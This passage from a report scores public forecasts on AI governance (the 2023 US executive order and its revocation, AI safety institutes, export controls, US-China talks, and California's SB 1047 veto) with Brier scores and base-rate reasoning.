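The two governments did act in 2024, but none of these questions covered what they did. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May, and in November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest and the nuclear agreement the most significant advance. The agreement limits one use of AI, is not backed by a treaty and does nothing to monitor development.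 A question about any joint US–China limit on the use of AI would have resolved Yes, and a forecaster who gave the treaty a 1% chance could have given such a limit 5% or 50%. The crowd's good score on the treaty therefore does not show whether it expected the nuclear agreement. The same is true of the State of AI Report's correct but general prediction of limited progress on global governance.

### Who would attend and sign

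Public forecasts of who would attend the summits, host them or sign their declarations are scarce. The best documented doubt before Bletchley was whether China would attend. The British government had said that Beijing accepted its invitation, but a week before the summit Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, according to The Independent's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). He was being politically cautious and gave no usable probability. Chinese officials did attend, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, judged China's involvement significant.

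The refusals in Paris were a much bigger surprise to anyone who had followed the first two summits, and no forecasting question appears to have covered them. The closest was Manifold's *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety*, which stood at 56% with ten traders shortly before the summit. It would resolve Yes if governments or companies cancelled or denied at least as many earlier commitments and proposals as there were new ones.

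The outcome under that rule is unclear. If the new policies from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI count as new commitments, they might outnumber any that were cancelled, which would mean a No. But the companies published them in the run-up to the summit to keep a promise made in Seoul, so they may not count. If they don't, and the summit secured no new commitments of its own, the market's rules pointed to Yes, unless the most-read press article about the summit treated work on extinction risks neutrally or favorably. One trader objected early on that counting commitments was a poor way to measure safety.

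The creator's reasons are more useful than the price. The creator pointed out that France had chosen advisers, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who were hostile to regulation aimed at extreme risks, and that France had its own incentives to join the race to build advanced AI. They therefore expected people to use the summit to argue against regulation. Vance did so in Paris, and according to CSIS, France used the summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment. The creator was right about the summit's general direction but hadn't specifically predicted the American and British refusals.

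### The founding of the institutes

In the days around the Bletchley summit, the UK and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The institutes have no power to forbid anything, but they employ people who understand the models, and a government that wants to regulate later will need such people.

Britain already had the beginnings of a safety institute. In April 2023 the government had committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models under Ian Hogarth (*Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*). Sunak announced the British institute in a speech on 26 October (*Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*). Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute during the summit. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards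 agency, and its job was to write guidelines and develop tests.

No forecasting question seems to have covered the creation of either institute, though both were quick and fairly concrete government responses to AI. Forecasters' scores therefore include the Bletchley question, which resolved No in the same weeks, but not the institutes. Someone who counted only resolved questions would underestimate what governments did in the autumn of 2023.

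Canada followed more slowly, and traders did make a forecast about its institute. Its April 2024 budget set aside $50 million for one. Manifold's *Will Canada have an AI Safety Institute before the end of 2025?* required good evidence of an agency comparable to the British and American ones, and a bare website would probably not be enough. In different copies of the page, the price was 86% with four traders, 71% with five and 81% with six. All three prices date from after the press reported the institute's launch, so traders were judging whether an institute that formally existed would start working.

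The market resolved Yes on 11 October 2025. A trader who checked the institute's website found no list of named staff and no publications, but found a public consultation and a contribution of one million to a British project. The market's creator could have waited for more evidence before resolving it, but the signed errors of −0.14 to −0.29 suggest that these few people slightly underestimated how likely the government was to follow through.

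### Survival, funding and new names

The US institute was much more exposed to politics. It was about to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes when Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (Haven, 2024) described doubts about whether the network could last under a president who had promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

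Much of the pessimism came from the belief that revoking the order would end the institute. After Trump revoked it in January 2025, Robert Cousineau, a Manifold trader, reasoned this way and bet that the institute would close. Cousineau later reported in *Robert Cousineau's Shortform* that he had sold the shares because the institute depended less on the order than he had expected. He now guessed, "without much confidence", that Trump would reorganize and rebrand the institute to focus on accelerating national AI progress. Whitford (2025) had reached a similar view by 29 January, writing in *Could a rebranded US AI Safety Institute prevail under Trump?* that the institute seemed headed for a rebrand at the very least.

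Opinion then became more pessimistic. In February, Axios reported that NIST staff were preparing for 497 job cuts, which they believed would leave the institute "gutted" (*US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*). The next day, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) said the institute seemed "effectively done for". In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attacked the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and gave the center the added task of opposing burdensome foreign rules. Whitford and Cousineau had been right, however, as the center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

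Two Manifold markets on the survival of the US AI Safety Institute resolved in opposite ways after the institute was renamed. *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?*, with 11 traders, resolved Yes on 12 June 2025. *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, with 65 traders, resolved No in January 2026 because moderators judged that the government had restructured the same organization.

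The second market stood at 48% when it had 38 traders. That price dates from after the renaming, when traders were already asking whether a new name counted as a shutdown, so they were mostly betting on how someone would interpret the question, not on what the government would do. Reversing the question so that Yes means the institute survived gives a forecast of 52% and a signed error of −0.48. Under the other market's ruling, the error would have been +0.52. This price shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

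A market on the institute's funding avoided most of this difficulty. Before the election, nine traders on Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* gave a 34% chance that Congress would raise the institute's funding for the 2026 fiscal year if Trump won. The estimate fell to 30% by April 2025 and to 26% after the renaming, when the creator ruled that funding for CAISI would count. The creator expected Congress to keep the budget about the same. If it does, the market resolves No, and the pre-election forecast has a signed error of +0.34 and a Brier score of 0.116. That forecast was fairly high, given that Biden had created the institute and Trump had good reason to neglect it.

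The UK institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, and narrowed its mission toward security. Nobody seems to have opened a forecasting question about this. Forecasters had watched the American institute because a new president threatened it, but the British government had been in office since July 2024 and hadn't threatened to close its institute.

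| Forecast | Probability | When | Outcome | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty by the start of 2025 | 1% | October 2024 | No | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One developer endorses the G7 code | 99% | Just after closing | Yes | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Canadian institute by the end of 2025 (four traders) | 86% | After the launch | Yes | −0.14 | 0.020 |
| The same (five traders) | 71% | After the launch | Yes | −0.29 | 0.084 |
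| US institute not shut down in 2025 (38 traders) | 52% | After the renaming | Yes | −0.48 | 0.230 |

Only the questions about the treaty and the Canadian institute tested how well forecasters could predict what governments would do. The treaty was close to impossible in the time allowed, and the institute already had a budget and a launch announcement.

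## United States executive action: the 2023 order, its revocation and chip export controls

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The American safety institute continued to exist after the revocation, although many people thought it depended on the order. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as easily, so predicting how long one will last is largely a matter of predicting who will win the next election.

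### What the order required

Most of the order told agencies to carry out studies or write guidance, and Section 4.2 was the part that bound developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to make companies report any plans to train very powerful models. Companies also had to report how they protected the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report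 foreign customers who trained large models.

No model had yet reached 10^26 operations. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, cites an estimate that GPT-4 had used a fifth as much, and notes that the order did not specify what would happen if a company reported a dangerous model. The order also did not require a license, according to Axios (2023). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national security. One former military lawyer told Henshall that developers might challenge this use of the act in court. In December 2024, the seven traders on Manifold's *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2* gave an 11% chance that courts would reject the duty to report clusters. Trump revoked the order a few weeks later.

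### Expectations before October 2023

No one seems to have posed a forecasting question before 30 October 2023 on whether Biden would issue an order like this. The forecasting record therefore omits a fairly quick government response, as it does with the safety institutes.

Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* was apparently open by the summer of 2023 and counted executive orders. To resolve yes, it required an order or law meant to make it illegal for frontier companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. Biden's order only made companies report on such models. The market stood at 43% at some point after the order, according to a list of related markets on Manifold's *Will the US government adopt a mandatory labeling system for AI-generated content*. That was high, since neither Biden nor Trump issued such an order and Congress passed no such law by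 the end of 2025. The signed error would be +0.43, but the price is undated, so this is only rough evidence.

Manifold's *Will the US government require AI labs to run safety/alignment evals* drew 46 traders and stood at 20% in an undated copy of the page. After the order came out, one trader argued that section 4.2 would be enough for a Yes once NIST had written its testing guidance. Another objected that a company could comply by reporting that it had run no tests. The objection was reasonable, because the order required companies to share test results but did not clearly require them to run tests. The order was revoked before the market's deadline at the end of 2025.

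Some policy analysts described their expectations, which had erred in both directions. *Reactions to the Executive Order* reports that Neil Chilson had feared new government agencies and perhaps international agreements. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation was "pleasantly surprised" that the order kept a threshold based on computing power. Both spoke after the fact, so their remarks can't be scored.

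### Would the order last?

In January 2024, Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) asked whether a president would revoke or "materially amend" the order before November 2028. About 30 people made forecasts, and their last combined forecast was 88.5%. The question resolved Yes on 20 January 2025.

Yes on this question mostly means less constraint, so the sign of its error has to be reversed. The crowd gave the order an 11.5% chance of surviving intact, for a signed error of about +0.12 and a Brier score of 0.013. The forecast before the election is a much better test, because by January 2025 Trump had won and had been promising to cancel the order for over a year.

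The crowd's baseline score gives a rough estimate of its forecast before the election. The score was 8.0, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and complete confidence in the right answer earns 100. Metaculus averages this score over the question's planned life and counts each day after an early resolution as zero. The question was open for 367 of a planned 1,748 days, so the crowd averaged about 38 while it was open, the score a constant forecast of 65% would earn. If the crowd stood near 88.5% from the election onward, its typical forecast before the election was about 60%.

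On this estimate, forecasters gave the order about a 40% chance of surviving, and the signed error was +0.40. The average doesn't separate the months before the Republican platform of 8 July 2024, which promised repeal, from the months after it. The platform shouldn't have moved the forecast much in any case. Trump had said on 2 December 2023, before the question opened, that he would cancel the order "on day one", according to Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?*

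### How the election divides the forecast

A forecast of 60% may look like doubt about whether Trump would keep a promise, but it could come from somebody who was nearly certain that Trump would. The probability of revocation has two parts:

P(revoked) = P(Trump wins) × P(revoked if Trump wins) + P(Trump loses) × P(revoked if Trump loses)

Suppose a forecaster gives Trump a 50% chance of winning, a 95% chance of revoking or amending the order if he wins, and a 30% chance that somebody else will do so if he loses. The forecast is then

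0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625

These figures are illustrative, but the 50% is realistic. In late January 2024, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) reported that Metaculus and the betting site PredictIt had the election at 50-50, while Manifold favored Biden and Polymarket favored Trump. The 30% allows for the long deadline, which would have given a Democratic president almost a full term to amend the order. That president might have made it stricter, which would also have resolved the question Yes.

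The day after the election, the same forecaster should move from 62.5% to 95%, even without learning anything new about AI policy. If Trump had lost, the forecast should have fallen to 30%. The forecaster's expected Brier score before the election is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Knowing the winner would cut it to 0.129, so uncertainty about the election accounts for nearly half of the expected score.

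This becomes a bigger problem when many questions depend on the same election. If ten policy questions each had a forecast of 62.5% built from the same figures, forecasters would expect about six to resolve Yes. Nine or ten would if Trump won, but only about three would if he lost. Either way, the forecasters would be off by about three questions, all in one direction. Somebody who treated the ten questions as independent would conclude that the forecasters misunderstood AI policy, when they may have understood it perfectly well but faced a close election.

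After the 2024 election, AI questions that assumed a continuing federal policy dropped out of the record, while the question on whether the policy would end stayed in. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find before 2026 that a model had reached the order's 10^26 threshold. It stood at 90% with 32 forecasters, and Metaculus annulled it on the day the order was revoked. Manifold's *If Harris is elected, will there be an executive order or legislation* had already become void on 6 November.

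One remedy is to ask about policy separately for each possible winner. In December 2023, Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2023) asked whether companies would still have to report on their models at the end of 2025. In November 2025, 43 forecasters gave this a 3% chance, but the order had been revoked ten months earlier. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, an undated copy of the question with 18 traders, shows 12%. A forecast from early 2024 would be far more useful than either because it would show whether people doubted that Trump would keep his promise or only that he would win.

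### Analysts after the election

Once Trump had won, the experts largely agreed. On 7 November 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) predicted that Trump would "radically scale back" the executive branch's work on best practices for AI companies. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that experts considered repeal the most obvious of Trump's next steps on AI. The dated predictions collected by Improve the News differ mainly in timing and confidence:

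| Analyst | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Colin Crowell | 8 November 2024 | Trump will rescind the order |
| Samuel Hammond | 8 November 2024 | Repeal on day one is likely |
| Peter van der Putten | 13 November 2024 | Repeal is probable |
| Mintz (law firm) | 14 November 2024 | Repeal of most or all of it is likely, possibly on day one |
| Oliver Roberts | 15 December 2024 | Revocation in January 2025 |
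| Skadden (law firm) | 14 January 2025 | Trump may repeal some or all of it |

None of them gave a percentage. Roberts's prediction is the easiest to check because it included a month, and it was right. Hammond predicted the exact day correctly more than two months ahead. Skadden was the most cautious, although it wrote only six days before the revocation. The crowd's last forecast of 88.5% was also a little low by comparison, especially since a partial change would have counted. Some people in the crowd may not have updated their forecasts after the election.

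Analysts had more trouble predicting what Trump would keep. Mintz (2024) thought Trump might preserve or expand the order's national security provisions, including those on data centers. Trump revoked the whole order but kept a separate, last-minute Biden order that opened federal land to AI data centers, as MPR News' *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025) reported. Mintz therefore identified one of Trump's priorities but not how he would act on it.

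A Yes resolution also doesn't measure how much constraint the revocation removed. By October 2024, agencies had completed more than a hundred actions under the order, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Axios (2024) noted in December that the order had largely left the private sector alone and that agencies would have carried out much of it before Trump took office. Two days after the revocation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) asked whether much remained to repeal.

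Ongoing work was easier to stop than finished work. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies froze ongoing work as soon as Trump acted. The reporting duties were also ongoing, and of the provisions lost, they mattered most for developers.

Trump's later orders did not restore those duties. A December 2025 order targeted state AI laws, according to the State of AI Report. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced cyber models with the government. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, according to Fortune (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models before choosing the voluntary process.

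### Export controls in 2025

Forecasts about export controls are a better test of how well people understood the new administration, because forecasters already knew who was president. Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule". It required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

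The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* asked whether new US controls on advanced chips, cloud access or model weights would take effect under Trump between 1 May and 31 December 2025. The controls had to apply broadly, so a measure against one country or company did not count. The crowd's final forecast was 5%, and the question resolved No.

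The crowd's consensus forecast was 10% in December 2025, down from 55% on 9 May and 56% on 31 July. The two earlier figures are inferred from drops of 45 and 46 points shown on two forecasters' copies of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page.

On 8 May, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that the administration meant to repeal the rule and replace it with a simpler framework. The May figure was understandable, because the question could have resolved Yes if the replacement had contained any new worldwide restriction. But IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the government left the old rule unenforced after announcing that it would rescind and replace it, and no qualifying replacement took effect in 2025.

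Most of the later fall could have happened simply because less time remained. Suppose forecasters thought that a new control was equally likely to take effect on any day. A 56% chance with 154 days left would then shrink to 1 − 0.44^(26/154), or about 13%, with 26 days left. The crowd was at 10% by then, so forecasters need only have become slightly more doubtful that new controls were coming. The summer forecasts are harder to explain. By the same calculation, 55% on 9 May should have fallen to about 40% by the end of July without news, but the forecast was 56%. Either forecasters had become more confident that controls were coming, or many of them had not updated.

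Excluding single-country measures made No more likely, since much of American chip policy targets China. But even the rules on China were loosening. On 13 January 2026, the Commerce Department formally allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China after case-by-case review, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The decision departed significantly from what Mintz (2024) had expected in August 2024, when it predicted that either presidential candidate would take a hard line against China's exploitation of American AI advances.

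The crowd did better on a narrower question, *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), which drew 48 forecasters. The crowd's last forecast was 1%, and the question resolved No. The deadline was close by then, which also made the outcome easier to predict.

The table codes every question so that Yes means more constraint. The estimate for the period before the election comes from the baseline score.

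| Question | Forecast | When | Outcome | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order survives intact | About 40% | Before the November 2024 election | No | +0.40 | 0.160 |
| The same | 11.5% | Last forecast | No | +0.12 | 0.013 |
| New broad export controls in 2025 | 55% | 9 May 2025 | No | +0.55 | 0.303 |
| The same | 56% | 31 July 2025 | No | +0.56 | 0.314 |
| The same | 10% | Early December 2025 | No | +0.10 | 0.010 |
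| Limits on Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 | 1% | Last forecast | No | +0.01 | 0.0001 |

All the errors are positive, so forecasters expected more constraint than occurred. But the six rows cover only three questions, and the error in the pre-election forecast on Biden's order mostly reflects uncertainty about who would win the presidency. The export-control forecasts from May and July are the strongest evidence of over-prediction in this set.

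By late 2025 forecasters may have become too skeptical. In November the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), which covered controls "explicitly targeting frontier AI model development" by 31 July 2026. The crowd put the probability at 11% in early December, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. During 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, the American Action Forum reports. If that restriction came before the deadline and a limit on access counts as targeting development, the signed error would be −0.89. Otherwise it would be +0.11, unless another control qualified.

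## California's SB 1047 and the veto

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on their largest models but not to make them safe. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have gone further. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. While Newsom was deciding, forecasters debated in writing whether his usual veto rate was a useful guide for such an unusual bill. Their arguments are worth examining because most crowd forecasts come without reasons.

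### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) describes in detail the final version, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a computing threshold adapted from Biden's order. The bill also covered existing models that a developer had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning, or training further.

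The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as attacks with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and take reasonable care to avoid causing such harms. Before using or releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. They would also have had to remain able to shut down every copy under their control and hire an outside auditor each year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general would have enforced it.

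The February version was stricter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed it in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). It would have required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and to take extra precautions if it could not. It would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance. Amendments in August removed the agency and the criminal penalties for perjury, limited what the state could do before any harm occurred, and replaced a standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom.

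The amendments make early and late forecasts harder to compare, because the bill that could have become law in September was less restrictive than the February version. In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz judged the amended bill more likely to pass but less beneficial. Samuel Hammond, who had been pleasantly surprised by Biden's order, had thought the original bill went too far but called the amended version very reasonable.

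### How it reached the governor

The state Senate first passed the bill on 21 May (Midha, 2024, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*), by 32 votes to 1 (Scott Aaronson, *In Support of SB 1047*). The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the amended version on 15 August, and by the end of the month the bill had passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate again 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten. Senate votes against it had risen from one to nine, even though the amendments had weakened the bill.

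Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* recounts that Anthropic told Newsom the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, without formally endorsing it, and that Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. Several of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, according to CalMatters (2024). Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

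After the legislature's vote, the outcome depended on Governor Gavin Newsom. The legislature can override a veto with two thirds of both houses, but it last did so in 1979, according to LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* (2024). Newsom gave little indication of what he would do. Asked about the bill in May, he said that lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the risk of overdoing it. On 17 September he said he was undecided, as *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024) reported the next day.

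There were signs, however, that Newsom might veto the bill. CalMatters cited his recent agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia and other AI projects as reasons to doubt his willingness to regulate AI. In the weeks before the veto, he also warned that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on the industry.

### Probabilities from February to September

When Mowshowitz wrote about the bill in February, he had already opened a market on whether it would become law, apparently Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* A version that offered cash prizes had 103 traders. The market could resolve yes only if a "substantively similar" bill became law, but because of the veto, the market's creator never had to decide whether amendments had gutted the bill.

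On 2 May, Mowshowitz (2024), in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, wrote that Manifold gave the bill a "substantial chance" of becoming law and that the price had not moved during a week of loud objections. He gave no figure. At that stage the probability had two parts:

P(law) = P(passes the legislature) × P(no veto, given that it passes)

Base rates give a rough estimate for this formula. Of 30 AI bills introduced in California that year, 20 passed both houses, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracking California's Proposed AI Legislation*. If two thirds of bills pass and the governor accepts 85% of those, a bill has about a 57% chance of becoming law. Nobody could have known in spring that 20 of the 30 would pass, but the calculation shows why the meaning of a price depends on its date. A price of 57% in May would have been consistent with near-routine approval by Newsom, while the same price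 after the legislature's vote would have meant serious doubt that he would accept the bill.

Between the legislature's final vote and Newsom's veto, a forum user called Akash asked why people gave a veto about a 50% chance, and pointed to Manifold as the only evidence for such a high figure. This was probably before 20 September, when the market probability of a veto was already much higher.

A copy of Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* from 20 September has the most detailed forecast. Its 35 traders gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature, and 6% of Newsom letting the bill become law unsigned by not acting by the deadline, for a 23% chance of enactment. On the same day, Manifold's main market put enactment at 26%, and another market put a veto at 75%.

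A fourth price, 23%, comes from Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question *Will California Senate Bill 1047*. It reflects Manifold traders' bets on how Metaculus would resolve the question, not the Metaculus crowd's own forecast. The wording also differed, since Metaculus required the governor to sign the bill before 1 October. Strictly, a law without a signature would have counted as No, so traders who believed the three-way market should have put this one at 17%. The six-point gap doesn't matter much with only 28 traders, but it suggests that some of them traded on the title instead of the criteria. The 6% for an unsigned law was probably too high anyway, because California's governors rarely let bills become law that way.

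Manifold's probability of a veto rose from about 50% to about 75% in at most three weeks. Newsom's remarks about a chilling effect may explain much of the rise, but no daily probabilities are available to confirm this. The approaching deadline should not have lowered the chance of Yes, as deadlines usually do, because the bill would have become law if Newsom had done nothing.

On Polymarket, 519 traders exchanged $554,000 on the bill, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. The last trades put the probability of enactment at about 0.1%, but they almost certainly took place after the veto. Polymarket's rules kept trading open until 30 September in case the legislature overrode Newsom, so the final prices don't show whether traders foresaw the veto.

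### The base-rate dispute

Akash's question was based on Newsom's usual veto rate of about 15%, which was accurate. *How Many Bills Usually Get to California's Governor?* (2024), by the lobbyist Chris Micheli, gives a rate of 14.9% for 2023. Micheli's *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* lists 189 vetoes of 1,206 bills in 2024, or 15.7%, against a ten-year average of 15%. Akash allowed that controversial bills might be vetoed more often but saw little sign that SB 1047 had been controversial among California's politicians.

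Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who held one of the largest positions against the bill on Manifold, replied that 50% was far too low and put the chance of a veto at about 80%. He thought Newsom would not want to anger Pelosi or the technology companies and had little to gain by signing. He gave the base rate little weight because the bill was far more controversial than usual. He found Pelosi's statement especially telling because national leaders rarely denounce state bills. Another participant believed she had never before opposed a state bill by a California Democrat.

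Akash then asked why the legislature had passed the bill by such wide margins if Pelosi and the technology companies were so powerful. Part of the answer was that Pelosi spoke up late. Nanda also argued that people blame a governor personally for signing a bill, while few notice how one legislator votes, and that Newsom cared more about national opinion because he wanted to be president.

Another trader with a large position against the bill disputed that it had been uncontroversial. Seven Democrats had voted No, and others had not voted, which he took as polite opposition. He guessed that few bills reaching Newsom had drawn more Democratic opposition, but admitted he had not checked. He largely agreed with Nanda's reasoning but put the probability of a veto at 60%.

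The disagreement was about how much evidence it takes to move away from a base rate, and Bayes' rule gives a way to measure it. In the form of odds, the rule is

odds of a veto, given the evidence = usual odds of a veto × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence for a veto is the ratio of how often it appears among bills that governors veto to how often it appears among bills they accept. A veto rate of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or 0.18. Raising the probability of a veto to 50%, or odds of 1, requires a ratio of about 5.7. Reaching 60% requires 8.5, and reaching Nanda's 80% requires almost 23.

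A likelihood ratio of 23 is high but not absurd for a bill opposed by both leaders of the governor's own party and the state's biggest industry. Forecasters risked counting the same evidence twice, because Pelosi's statement, the letter from members of Congress and the companies' lobbying were partly one campaign. Someone who assigned each a ratio of 3 and multiplied them would get 27 and a veto probability of 83%, but the right ratio for all three together might be only 6. There was also evidence that Newsom would sign, including the polls, the support of some AI companies and amendments that Wiener had designed partly to win him over.

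Narrowing the reference class is another way to adjust a base rate, but the obvious choices did not help here. Governors veto a larger share of the bills that arrive at the end of a session, but using those bills would have raised the chance of a veto only to 19%. By 28 September, Newsom had vetoed 102 of the 526 bills he had acted on since the legislature adjourned (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Gavin Newsom is vetoing one of every five bills, here's why*, 2024). Using AI bills would have wrongly suggested that Newsom would sign, because he signed 18 of them that year (MultiState, *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*). The relevant class was bills that the governor's national allies strongly opposed, and nobody in the discussion had a count of those.

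### Emotional hedging

The trader who said 60% added that his position on Manifold was largely "an emotional hedge". Someone who wants a bill to pass can bet that it will fail, so that a veto at least brings some winnings. He wrote that without this motive he would have bet much less, though on the same side.

Hedging matters because it breaks the link between a price and a belief. Suppose a trader thinks a veto has probability p, and values a dollar won after a veto k times as much as a dollar lost after a signature. Buying a contract that pays one dollar on a veto remains worthwhile up to a price of

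c = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If k is 1, the trader has no wish to hedge and stops buying when the price c reaches p. If p is 60% and k is 1.5, the trader keeps buying until the price reaches 69%. An observer who treats that price as the trader's belief will overestimate it by nine points. The same applies to play money if winning the bet would console the trader for the outcome.

Other traders can profit by betting against a hedger, so a hedge should have little effect on the price in a busy market. But in a market with a few dozen participants, one large hedge can keep the price away from what most of them believe. This trader was among the three largest holders of No when the price was about 50%, so the rest of the market may have put the bill's chances higher than that.

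Here the hedge moved the price toward the outcome and made the market look more accurate, but on a bill that passes it would do the opposite. If many Manifold traders want AI regulation and hedge against disappointment, they will push down the prices of the laws they favor, and a negative signed error on those markets would partly reflect traders' hopes rather than their expectations. One trader's remark is no evidence that such hedging is common, and traders who bet on the result they want would push prices the other way.

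### Scoring the forecasts

The table gives each veto forecast as a probability of enactment, so that Yes means more constraint. The base-rate row is the forecast of someone who knew only that Newsom accepted about 85% of bills.

| Forecast | When | Enactment | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | After the final vote | 85% | +0.85 | 0.72 |
| Manifold, as Akash described it | After the final vote | About 50% | +0.50 | 0.25 |
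| Trader who was hedging | After the final vote | 40% | +0.40 | 0.16 |
| Neel Nanda | After the final vote | 20% | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| Manifold's main market | 20 September | 26% | +0.26 | 0.07 |
| Manifold's three-way market | 20 September | 23% | +0.23 | 0.05 |

Because the bill failed, the errors could only be positive, so their size is more informative than their direction. The market's 50% forecast noticeably overestimated government action, and the market had corrected about half of that error by 20 September. Nanda's 80% is the most impressive forecast in the table because he made it while the market was still near 50%. He also gave his reasons in advance.

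The base-rate forecast for SB 1047 scored 0.72, almost three times as bad as a coin toss, but a method that works well across a thousand bills will do very badly on some of them. A forecaster who gave every 2024 bill an 85% chance of being signed would have scored 0.72 on each of the 189 that Newsom vetoed and about 0.02 on each of the 1,017 he signed, for an average of 0.13. The score on SB 1047 therefore doesn't show that base rates are useless for unusual bills, especially since the veto is part of why the bill is famous.

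The evidence from one veto can be measured in the same way as the evidence about Pelosi. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governors veto 15% of bills like SB 1047 and that they veto 80%. A veto is 0.80 / 0.15, or about 5.3, times as likely under the second view, so this person should now be about 84% confident in that view. But the veto is weak evidence for choosing between more plausible views. It is only 1.5 times as likely if the true chance was 77% as if it was 50%, so the outcome cannot show whether the market was wrong in early September or right to be uncertain.

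By contrast, Newsom signed SB 942, a bill on labeling AI-generated content. On the same copied page of 20 September, Manifold gave it a 61% chance of becoming law. The market's Brier score was 0.15, while the base rate of 85% would have scored 0.02, so traders were too willing to depart from the base rate. These two bills show that adjusting the base rate for an unusual bill can fail in either direction, but a fair test would need a list of bills that people had called unusual before the governor acted, with the result for each.

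### What forecasters made of the governor's reasons

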